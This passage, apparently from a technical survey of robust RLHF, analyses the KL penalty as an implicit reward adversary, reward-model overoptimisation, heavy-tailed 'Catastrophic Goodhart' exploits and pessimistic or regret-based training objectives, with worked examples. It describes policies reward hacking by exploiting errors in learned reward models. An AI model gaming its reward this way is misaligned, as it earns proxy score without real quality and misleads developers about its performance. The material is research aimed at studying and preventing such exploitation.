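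The result also depends on whether the adversary moves before or after seeing the response. In the worked example, it commits to its weights before the policy draws a response, which is why mixing $a$ and $b$ helps. Horwitz and colleagues apply their risk measures to each response separately, which under the entropic measure corresponds to an adversary that moves after seeing the response. Against that adversary, in the example at $\tau' = 0.3$, $a$ has a soft minimum of 0.607 and $b$ has 0.600, so a policy with no penalty of its own would always play $a$ and give the minority nothing. The same policy plays $b$ almost half the time against an adversary that has to commit first.

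## The reward adversary implied by the KL penalty

Standard RLHF is already a max-min problem with an implicit adversary. The penalty $\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ equals the largest drop in expected reward that this adversary could cause by altering the reward function, within a limit that depends on $\tau$ and the reference policy. Standard RLHF therefore guarantees robustness to some errors in the reward model.

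### From the penalty to the adversary

Fix one prompt. Suppose an adversary subtracts a perturbation $\delta(y)$ from the reward of each response, so that the policy receives $r(y) - \delta(y)$. A positive perturbation lowers the reward and a negative one raises it. The adversary may choose any perturbation that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{\delta(y)/\tau}\big] \le 1.$$

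If the adversary leaves every reward unchanged, the average is exactly 1. If it cuts the reward of one response, it has to raise the reward of another to keep the average within the limit. Because the exponential grows quickly, large cuts increase the average disproportionately.

The claim is that the penalty is the largest average cut the adversary can impose on the policy:

$$\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\delta(y)] \quad \text{subject to the limit.}$$

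To prove it, treat a permitted perturbation as a reward. The harm it does minus the penalty is then the ordinary RLHF objective, whose maximum is $\tau$ times the logarithm of the normalising constant:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\delta] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le \tau\log\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\delta(y)/\tau} \le 0.$$

The last step is the adversary's limit. So no permitted perturbation does more harm than the penalty. The perturbation $\delta_\pi(y) = \tau\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))$ does exactly that much harm, and it meets the limit because its exponentials average to $\sum_y \pi(y) = 1$. (Where the policy gives a response zero probability, the formula gives minus infinity, and the maximum is a limit.) Substituting this into the RLHF objective gives

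$$\max_\pi\big\{\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big\} = \max_\pi\min_\delta\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[r-\delta].$$

This is an instance of convex duality, which rewrites a convex penalty as the result of a second optimisation. The guarantee is the same inequality rearranged. For every policy and every permitted perturbation,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r-\delta] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

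If the true reward is $r-\delta$, the policy's true average reward is at least the value of its regularised objective. For the optimal policy, that value is $\tau\log Z$, where $Z$ is the normalising constant in the closed-form solution.

A game with an explicit adversary therefore contains two adversaries. In the earlier guarantee for such a game, the policy's penalty appeared as a bonus on top of the value $V$. That bonus can instead pay for errors in the payoff:

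$$U(\pi^*,q) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\delta] \;\ge\; V - \tau'\,\mathrm{KL}(q\|q_0)$$

for every mixture of conditions $q$ and every permitted $\delta$. The designer can't claim both the bonus and this extra protection.

### Three responses and the indifference property

Suppose there are three possible responses with rewards 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference policy is uniform and $\tau = 0.5$.

| Response | Reward | Optimal policy | Worst perturbation | Perturbed reward |
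|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.24 | −0.15 | 0.65 |
| C | 0 | 0.09 | −0.65 | 0.65 |

The adversary lowers the reward of A, which the policy produces more often than the reference does, and raises the rewards of B and C, which the policy produces less often. The policy's average reward falls from 0.79 to 0.65, and the difference of 0.13 is the KL penalty.

All three perturbed rewards are equal, so shifting probability between the responses does not change the expected perturbed reward. The optimal policy is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\tau}/Z$, so its worst perturbation is $\tau\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = r - \tau\log Z$, and subtracting this from $r$ leaves $\tau\log Z$ for every response. If one response had a higher perturbed reward than the others, producing it more often would raise the expected perturbed reward, so the policy and perturbation would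 not form a saddle point.

The policy's probabilities still matter despite this indifference. Any policy earns 0.65 against this particular perturbation, but if the policy changed, the adversary would change the perturbation too. A policy that always chose A would have its reward cut by $0.5\log 3 \approx 0.55$, leaving 0.45. A policy that stayed at the reference would lose nothing to the adversary but would earn only 0.5. As in Pick-a-Hand, the player mixes to avoid being exploited.

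In *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Ortega and Lee (2014) derived both the adversary and the indifference property for a single decision. Their adversary faces a penalty that grows exponentially with the perturbation, rather than a fixed limit. The penalty omits a factor of $\tau$. This omission shifts every perturbation by the same constant and leaves the policy unchanged.

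In *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021) extended the duality to sequences of decisions and to any objective that is concave in how often the policy takes each action in each situation. They also proved that the regularised policy is optimal for the worst-case reward. For a single response under a KL penalty, this result is not very informative, because the worst-case rewards are all equal and so every policy is optimal.

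The explicit limit on the perturbation and the guarantee in the form used here come from *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022). The paper also covers a wider family of divergences, some of which can drive a response's probability to zero, and indifference can then fail. In one two-action example, the perturbed rewards are 1.05 for the action the policy always takes and 0.95 for the one it never takes.

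### Does more regularisation give more robustness?

*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) studied policies that receive a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices. In the experiments, simulated robots trained with the bonus learned several routes to a goal, some of which still worked after the researchers changed the environment. When they moved the hole in a peg-insertion task by 1.5 or 2 cm in the worst direction, only the robot trained with the bonus still succeeded. In a pushing task, only the policy with the largest bonus withstood large disturbances.

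Their theory also implied that a larger entropy bonus gives more robustness to changes in the environment. But in an appendix they found, somewhat to their surprise, that the set of rewards the guarantee covers shrinks as the weight on entropy rises.

Brekelmans and colleagues traced the disagreement to a constant. With $N$ responses, the entropy of a policy equals $\log N$ minus its KL divergence from the uniform policy. An entropy bonus and a KL penalty towards the uniform policy therefore produce the same optimal policy, but their objectives differ by $\tau\log N$. Because the guarantee concerns the value of the objective, this constant changes which rewards the guarantee covers.

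In the three-response example, the entropy objective has value 1.20, which is higher than any of the original rewards, so no policy could earn that much unless the rewards were raised. The adversary's constraint is therefore $\sum_y e^{\delta(y)/\tau} \le 1$, with a sum in place of an average. Each term is positive, so each must be below 1, and the adversary must raise every reward. A larger $\tau$ brings each term closer to 1, which forces the adversary to raise the rewards further and shrinks the set it can choose from.

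With the KL penalty, the original reward is always in the set, and a larger $\tau$ enlarges the set. This follows from the limit itself, because if $e^{\delta/\tau}$ averages at most 1, then so does any smaller positive power of it. A larger set comes with a weaker promise, however:

| $\tau$ | Optimal policy (A, B, C) | Guaranteed reward | Largest possible cut to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99, 0.01, 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
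| 0.5 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.51, 0.31, 0.19 | 0.58 | 1.10 |

The KL form resolves the dispute by showing that more regularisation gives more robustness, in the sense that the guarantee covers more rewards. But a larger $\tau$ doesn't necessarily give a better policy under the true reward. Brekelmans and colleagues note that the guaranteed value falls as the adversary grows stronger, and Eysenbach and Levine point out that a policy robust to everything might have to do nothing.

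### Which reward errors the guarantee covers

The adversary's limit depends only on $\tau$ and the reference policy, not on how many comparisons the reward model was trained on or where its errors tend to occur. Errors that look minor can violate this limit. Since the exponentials must average at most 1, the perturbation itself must average at most 0 under the reference policy. A reward model that overrates some responses and is exactly right about the rest therefore always violates the limit.

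Part of this problem is only apparent, because comparisons never fix the absolute level of the reward. For an arbitrary error $\delta = r - r_{\mathrm{true}}$, subtracting the constant $\tau\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e^{\delta/\tau}]$ brings it within the limit. The guarantee for the optimal policy then becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r_{\mathrm{true}}] \;\ge\; \tau\log Z - \tau\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{\delta/\tau}\big].$$

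What matters to a developer is whether training improved on the reference policy. Subtracting the reference policy's true average reward from both sides gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r_{\mathrm{true}}] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r_{\mathrm{true}}] \;\ge\; G(r) - G(\delta), \qquad G(f) = \tau\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{f/\tau}\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[f].$$

$G$ is never negative and measures how much a function varies across the reference policy's responses, with extra weight on large positive values. For large $\tau$ it is approximately the variance divided by $2\tau$. So the inequality guarantees an improvement only if the learned reward varies more than its error does by this measure.

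In the example, suppose A's true reward is 0.7 and the reward model scores it as 1. The inequality guarantees the policy an average true reward of at least 0.53. The policy gets 0.59, and the reference policy gets 0.40. If A's true reward is 0 instead, the guarantee falls to 0.08. The policy then gets 0.12 and the reference policy gets 0.17, so training has done harm despite the KL penalty. This happens because the error varies more than the reward.

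*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) objects to relying on the penalty because the policy still maximises the same flawed reward within the region the penalty allows. The paper recommends correcting the reward instead, and cites recent large-scale training runs that succeeded without any KL penalty. At least one of these used rule-based rewards, so it is weaker evidence about learned reward models. The duality doesn't resolve the objection, because it describes the same optimal policy in different terms and adds no information to the reward model.

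### Heavy-tailed errors

No choice of $\tau$ gives any guarantee if the reward error is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, meaning that the probability of the error exceeding a value $x$ falls more slowly than every exponential $e^{-tx}$ with $t>0$. The average of $e^{\delta/\tau}$ is then infinite at every $\tau$, so the lower bound on the true reward is minus infinity.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that a policy can exploit such errors with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Their construction starts from the reference policy and raises the probability of responses scoring above some threshold $t$ to $c/t$. Since these responses score at least $t$, they add roughly $c$ or more to the average reward. As $t$ grows, the policy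 changes its behaviour less often, and if the reward has a heavy tail, the divergence shrinks to zero.

For example, suppose the probability of a score above $t$ is $1/t^2$. With $t$ equal to one million, the reference policy exceeds the threshold once in a trillion responses. Raising that probability to one in 100,000 adds at least 10 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of about 0.00015. If the probability were $e^{-t}$, the same gain would require a divergence of roughly 10 however high the threshold, because high scores would be much rarer.

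When the true quality of responses is light-tailed and the error in the learned reward is heavy-tailed, the learned reward can rise without limit while true quality stays no better than the reference policy's. Fixing the KL divergence at a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did in some experiments, may not help. Kwa and colleagues argue that a policy under such a constraint gains more learned reward by making rare exploits more extreme than by improving its ordinary answers.

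They also proved that if error and true quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper bound, then the optimal policy's true quality grows without limit as $\tau$ goes to zero. A weaker penalty is better in that case. But they think real reward models probably violate independence, since an error such as a preference for length is likely to depend on the same features as quality.

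To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. On 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model, Starling's scores looked approximately normal, and therefore light-tailed. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the smaller model's scores also looked normal, but Starling's were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 from the chat model and gain less than 0.03 in average reward, so it would exploit the reward model very poorly.

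This is reassuring for those two models, though a light-tailed reward only suggests that the error is light-tailed too. A model with a limited response length has finitely many possible scores, so its tail technically cannot be heavy. The result still matters if the largest scores are high enough that the distribution resembles a heavy-tailed one. A bounded reward function rules out the unlimited exploit, but a bounded error can still make the policy worse than the reference, as the example with A's true reward at 0 shows.

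### Measured errors and moving references

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bring the size of the reward model's error into the guarantee. They show that the average reward error under the trained policy is at most the root-mean-square error on the reward model's training distribution, multiplied by

$$\sqrt{1+\chi^2(D_\pi\|D_{\mathrm{train}})}.$$

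Here $D_\pi$ and $D_{\mathrm{train}}$ are the distributions of prompts and responses under the policy and in the reward model's training data. The $\chi^2$ divergence also measures the distance between distributions, but it penalises large probability ratios much more heavily than KL. In the three-response example, the multiplier is 1.24 if the training data are uniform. If A's true reward is 0, the resulting bound on the average error is 0.71, and the actual average error is 0.67.

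The multiplier can be large even when the KL divergence is small. In the heavy-tail example, the policy has a divergence of 0.00015 from the reference but a multiplier of about 10. Using the bound also requires knowing the error relative to the true reward, which, as the paper acknowledges, usually can't be determined from preference labels.

Tang and colleagues point out that developers, who estimate the KL penalty from sampled responses, often clip each log-ratio $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ to keep rare extreme values from destabilising training. Clipping changes the objective, and more samples don't remove the resulting error. The adversary's worst perturbation is $\tau$ times this log-ratio, so clipping leaves out part of the largest reward cuts. The value of the clipped objective can therefore be higher than the reward that the duality guarantees.

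The adversary's power depends on the reference as much as on the weight. It can cut the reward of a single response by at most $\tau\log(1/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))$, so it can make larger cuts to responses that the reference rarely produces, even if the reward model is accurate there. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) points out that, in practice, this leaves policies failing to explore high-reward responses that have little support under the initial model. The paper combines a penalty towards the initial model with one towards the current policy, and reports better results than its baselines. Two such penalties with weights $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ act like a single penalty of weight $\tau_1+\tau_2$ towards a weighted geometric average of the two policies. As training proceeds, responses that the policy has learned to produce become more likely under this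 average, so the implied adversary can cut their rewards by less.

*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) replaces the reference entirely with the policy that generated the training data, often an older checkpoint of the model. The method uses the indifference property as a training loss. It computes the perturbed reward of each response, which is the reward minus $\tau\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and adjusts the policy to reduce the variance of the perturbed reward across responses. This variance is zero exactly at the optimal policy. The method avoids computing $Z$, but the guarantee now concerns errors relative to the latest data-generating policy, so a series of small, individually safe steps can still take the policy far from the original model.

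In all of these methods, the KL weight on the policy also determines how far the implied adversary can perturb the reward. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) separates the two roles by adding an adversary with its own penalty weight $\tau'$. This adversary starts from a probability distribution that describes the designer's uncertainty about each response's reward, and shifts it towards lower values. The reduction is small for well-established rewards and grows with uncertainty, so the protection depends on evidence about the reward model. For simplicity, the paper then sets $\tau'$ equal to $\tau$.

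## When the adversary chooses the reward model

Unlike the adversary implied by the KL penalty, an explicit adversary can take into account how well each candidate reward fits the recorded comparisons. A reward that contradicts many comparisons is implausible, but one that differs from the learned reward only on responses nobody compared fits the data just as well. Pessimism means choosing the policy that does best under the least favourable plausible reward, mainly to limit overoptimisation.

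### Overoptimisation

Measuring overoptimisation requires knowing true quality throughout training, and asking people at every stage is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of these labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and tracked the gold score.

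They optimised in two ways, with PPO and with best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Both times the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they fitted the gold score with

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

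The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy's size and training data. With best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance. A KL penalty made the policy stop earlier on the same curve of gold score against distance from the initial policy, without improving the score at any given distance. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If the result holds generally, the penalty can stop training near the peak, but raising the peak requires a better reward.

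Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, true reward still rises with the proxy, only more slowly. A fall in true reward requires another kind of error, such as errors that grow as the policy moves into unfamiliar responses. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis in which an imperfect proxy can also lead to steady improvement, immediate decline, or a decline followed by an improvement.

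*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) extended the study to methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model, and found the same rise and fall.

How far a policy can safely move depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model responses as having independent, normally distributed rewards with standard deviation $s$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, they prove that the average gain over the initial policy is at most

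$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With $p = 1$, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the data limit only from $3.9s$ to $5.4s$. The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data, since a larger budget adds no achievable gain and risks overoptimisation.

The tests used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. The upper bound holds regardless of how the policy uses the comparisons, so in this theoretical model it also applies to training against an adversary. Pessimism can help a policy use limited data well, but it can't add information missing from the data.

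### An adversary that has to fit the comparisons

A simple explicit adversary chooses from a short list of reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) trains several proxy reward models and optimises the policy against their worst-case score, or against their average score minus a penalty for disagreement. Both methods protect only against errors that the models do not all share.

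Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, let the adversary choose from a whole class of reward functions but charge it for fitting the comparisons badly. Leaving out the average over prompts and dividing their objective by a constant, the payoff is

$$J(\pi,r) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}[r(y)] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \tau' L(r).$$

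Here $L(r)$ is the usual reward-model loss on the comparisons. The policy maximises $J$ and the adversary minimises it, so the adversary looks for a reward that scores the policy poorly but fits people's choices almost as well as the best-fitting reward does. When each pair has one label, $L(r)$ is a KL divergence from the recorded choices to the probabilities that $r$ predicts. The weight $\tau'$ on $L(r)$ is $1/\eta$ in the paper's notation.

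The payoff includes the baseline policy $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$ because comparisons determine only differences in reward. Without it, the adversary could lower every reward by the same amount, which would reduce the payoff without affecting the fit. In the experiments, the baseline is the distribution of preferred responses in the dataset.

Solving $\max_\pi\min_r J$ directly would mean finding a new worst-case reward for every candidate policy. Swapping the max and min makes the problem much easier. The payoff is concave in the policy, so the swap needs two conditions on the reward class. The class must be compact, and for any two rewards in it and any mixing proportion, it must contain a third reward whose payoff against every policy is no higher than the same mixture of the first two payoffs. A convex class, such as linear reward models with bounded weights, satisfies the second condition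 because the expected rewards are linear in $r$ and the loss is convex. The class of neural networks with a fixed architecture may not satisfy it.

After the swap, the policy faces a fixed reward $r$, and its best response $\pi_r$ is the exact solution of ordinary RLHF. Its maximum reward minus penalty is $\tau\log Z_r$, which leaves the adversary to minimise

$$\tau\log Z_r - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}[r(y)] + \tau' L(r).$$

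Rewriting the reward in terms of its optimal policy, as in DPO, cancels the $\log Z_r$ terms and turns $L(r)$ into the DPO loss. Dropping a constant and dividing by $\tau'$ gives

$$\min_\pi\; L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) + \frac{\tau}{\tau'}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big[-\log\pi(y)\big].$$

The second term is an imitation loss, the same loss developers use to train a model on example answers. The game thus reduces to DPO plus imitation of the baseline, and needs no separate reward model or alternating updates. The resulting policy also solves the original max-min problem, because every max-min policy is a best response to the worst-case reward, and the KL penalty makes that best response unique. The paper calls the method regularised preference optimisation. As $\tau'$ grows, the imitation term disappears and ordinary DPO remains.

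The paper illustrates the difference with three responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and the dataset contains one comparison, in which A beat B. Since the reference probabilities of A and B are equal, the DPO loss is

$$\log\Big(1 + \big(\pi(B)/\pi(A)\big)^{\tau}\Big).$$

This is lowest when $\pi(B) = 0$, however the remaining probability is split between A and C. A policy that gives A and C probability 0.5 each is therefore a solution, although its average true reward is 0.5, below the reference policy's 0.675. The imitation term $-\log\pi(A)$ removes the ambiguity by moving all the probability to A. In the original game, the policy avoids C because no comparison involves C, so the adversary can lower its reward without fitting the comparisons any worse. The policy would avoid C even if it were the best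 response.

### Coverage and the finite-sample guarantee

Liu, Lu and colleagues measure success by the gap in true reward between the trained policy $\hat\pi$ and any competing policy $\pi$. Suppose that the true reward belongs to the adversary's class and that all rewards lie between 0 and $R$. With $N$ comparisons, $\tau = 1/\sqrt N$ and $\tau'$ growing in proportion to $\sqrt N$, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the gap is at most

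$$\frac{\sqrt6\,(1+e^R)^2\,(C_{\mathrm{cov}}^2+1)\,\iota + 4\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}{4\sqrt N}.$$

The factor $\iota$ is $\sqrt{\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}$, where $\mathcal N$ is the number of reward functions needed to approximate the whole class closely. The coverage constant $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ is the largest ratio, over all rewards in the class, of a reward's error about the competitor's average advantage over the baseline to its root-mean-square error on the pairs in the dataset.

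In the three-response example, if the baseline always answers A and the competitor always answers B, the dataset records the relevant difference, so $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ is at most 1. If the competitor always answers C instead, a reward can fit the data exactly and still be wrong about C, so $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ is infinite and there is no guarantee. The data must cover the competitor but not every other policy, so a dataset that covers good responses well is enough.

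The bound's rate matters more than its constants. With $R = 5$, $C_{\mathrm{cov}} = 1$ and $\iota = 1$, which is optimistic for a large reward class, the bound drops below 5 only after about 30 million comparisons. Until then it is vacuous, because no gap can exceed the reward range.

In their experiments, Liu, Lu and colleagues added the imitation loss to the DPO training of two 7-billion-parameter chat models from the Zephyr series. They set $\eta = 0.005$, so $\tau' = 200$. At that weight, the adversary gains from a reward that raises the average loss by 0.01 only if that reward lowers the policy's advantage over the baseline by more than 2. With GPT-4 as the judge, the new method had win rates of 56% and 54% against DPO on 150 held-out prompts.

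With so few prompts, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, so neither win rate clearly differs from 50%. The new method also scored higher on two public benchmarks. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805 questions, the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 rose from 21.2% to 23.3% for one model and from 15.4% to 15.5% for the other. The probability of preferred responses also fell less than it did under DPO. The researchers treat that fall as a sign of overoptimisation, but the imitation loss raises this probability directly, so the smaller fall is weak evidence that true quality improved.

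### Training the reward model and policy against each other

An earlier method, *Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2023), uses almost the same game without reducing it to a single loss. It borrows the idea from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces samples and another learns to tell them from real data. The reward model is trained to widen the gap between its scores for high-quality "golden" answers and its scores for the policy's answers, while the policy is trained to raise its own score. The payoff is the same as in Liu, Lu and colleagues' game, with the golden answers as the baseline. Both players also have KL constraints, and the reward model's requires it to keep predicting human preferences.

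The two players take turns. The researchers first train the reward model on human comparisons and on pairs that mark a golden answer as better than the policy's answer. Then they train the policy against the new reward model with an existing method such as DPO. They aim to keep the reward model accurate on the policy's changing responses without collecting new human comparisons.

GPT-4 wrote the golden answers in the experiments. One round raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out human comparisons from 63.0% to 66.7%, and three rounds raised it to 67.6%. Continuing to train on the human comparisons alone gave only 63.5%. However, the reward model's predicted probabilities became less reliable, and their average calibration error rose from 0.019 to 0.033 after the first round. Without its constraint, the reward model's accuracy fell to 56.6%, too low to train a policy. An adversary that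 only has to separate golden answers from generated ones can use any difference between them, including differences that people don't care about.

With DPO, the adversarial reward model raised the policy's win rate over its starting model from 68.9% to 74.2%, with ties counted separately. Part of that gain may come from the 20,000 extra GPT-4 answers rather than the game. Fine-tuning directly on those answers gave lower scores than the adversarial method with DPO, so how the method used them also mattered.

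### Worst-case value and worst-case regret

Critics of pessimism argue that a policy that prepares for the worst reward may give up real improvements. How far this is true depends on the ambiguity set. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning* (Ahmed, Wang and Wang, 2026) lets each response's reward be wrong by at most $\kappa(y)$. The worst case is then $r(y)-\kappa(y)$, and the optimal policy is the ordinary one with each probability multiplied by $e^{-\kappa(y)/\tau}$ and rescaled. If every response is equally uncertain, the factors cancel and the policy stays the same.

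Ahmed and colleagues calculate $\kappa(y)$ from how often a response appears in comparisons and how those comparisons connect it to other responses. In a small grid world, the robust policy earned 6.9% more reward than DPO. In a language-model test, a related reweighting left preference accuracy at 58%. Their calculation suits a small set of responses that people compare repeatedly, but most responses in a language-model dataset appear only once.

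*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the adversary a shared budget instead. For each prompt, it may change the learned rewards by a total of at most $B$, adding up the absolute changes, which makes this an $\ell_1$ budget. To minimise the policy's value, it spends the whole budget on lowering the reward of the policy's most likely response. The policy therefore maximises

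$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - B\max_y\pi(y).$$

Suppose two responses have learned rewards 1 and 0.6, and $B = 1$. If the policy chooses the first with probability $p$, its worst-case value is $0.6 + 0.4p - \max(p,1-p)$. This rises until $p = 0.5$ and falls afterwards, so the best policy is 50/50. The same holds for any reward difference below 1. The learned ranking doesn't affect the best policy because the adversary can always reduce the reward of whichever response is more probable.

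Regret measures how much worse the policy does than the best policy under the same reward. Minimising the worst-case regret means solving

$$\min_\pi\max_{r'}\Big[\max_{\pi'}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi'}[r'(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r'(y)]\Big],$$

where $r'$ ranges over the rewards within the budget. In the example, the adversary can do the most harm by raising a reward. If it raises the first response's reward to 2, the policy loses 1.4 whenever it picks the second, for a regret of $1.4(1-p)$. If it raises the second response's reward to 1.6, the policy loses 0.6 whenever it picks the first, for a regret of $0.6p$. The larger of the two is smallest where they are equal, at $p = 0.7$.

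| Policy | Average learned reward | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 70/30 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Always the first response | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

Minimising regret keeps some of the learned ranking while hedging against errors in it. The paper proves that whenever the learned ranking is correct, the regret policy earns at least as much true reward as the worst-case-value policy, even if the scores are badly calibrated. This answers the objection that the approach is too conservative only when the ranking is correct. When the ranking is wrong, the regret policy can earn less. If the true rewards in the example were 0.6 and 1, the 70/30 policy would earn 0.72 and the 50/50 policy 0.80.

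With a large enough budget, both objectives lead towards a uniform distribution, which for a language model choosing among every possible response would be almost entirely meaningless text. The exact solution is also impossible to compute over so many responses, so the researchers approximate it within group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO samples several responses to each prompt and scores each one relative to the group's average. The researchers add a bonus for responses with a high learned reward and a low probability under the current policy. They also rescale probabilities within each group and let the budget grow with the KL divergence from the initial policy.

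They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on prompts from a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. The proxy and a larger gold model agreed on 85.7% of pairs. The table shows the highest gold reward each method reached during training, as an improvement over the initial policy, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Peak gold reward | KL at peak |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case regret, soft version with a growing budget | 1.43 | 32.5 |
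| GRPO | 1.27 | 38.8 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 27.2 |
| Worst-case regret, hard version | 1.17 | 29.1 |
| Reward-model ensemble with a disagreement penalty | 1.00 | 36.2 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 33.3 |

Worst-case value did much worse than no protection, which supports the criticism that it is too conservative. The advantage of regret depended on how the researchers implemented it. The hard version, which gives the entire bonus to one sampled response, scored below both GRPO and PPO. The researchers also used the gold model to set the initial budget and tune other settings. A developer would need human judgements to do this and to know when to stop at the peak.

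### Restricting the adversary

Another response to excessive caution is to rule out implausible rewards. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume that the true reward has a known correlation $c$ with the proxy on responses from the reference policy. After rescaling both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 there, the true reward equals $c$ times the proxy $\tilde r$ plus $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ times an uncorrelated remainder. The adversary can choose only the remainder, and the worst case is

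$$c\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde r] - \sqrt{1-c^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde r]^2}.$$

This is a lower bound on the policy's improvement over the reference. The term under the second square root measures how much of the policy's change from the reference is not proportional to the rescaled proxy. Suppose three responses have proxy rewards 1, 0.5 and 0 before rescaling, the reference policy is uniform and $c = 0.4$. A policy that always picks the best-scoring response has a worst case of $-0.16$, so it might do worse than the reference. The optimal policy picks the three responses with probabilities 2/3, 1/3 and 0. These probabilities differ from the reference in proportion to the rescaled proxy, so the second term is zero and the worst case is an improvement of 0.33.

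The bound covers only policies whose responses the reference policy could also produce, because the correlation doesn't constrain the rewards of other responses and the adversary can lower them without limit. An even less conservative version considers only rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as speed and acceleration in a traffic simulation. Policies trained this way had the best worst-case results over those features, but did worse when the true reward included other features.

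They did not try this version on language models. Their RLHF test used a 70-million-parameter proxy and an 8-billion-parameter model as the true reward. The general max-min method had a better worst case than an ensemble and than a method that penalises only $\chi^2$ divergence. Since the max-min method trains directly for this worst case, the result is weaker evidence about quality under the true reward.

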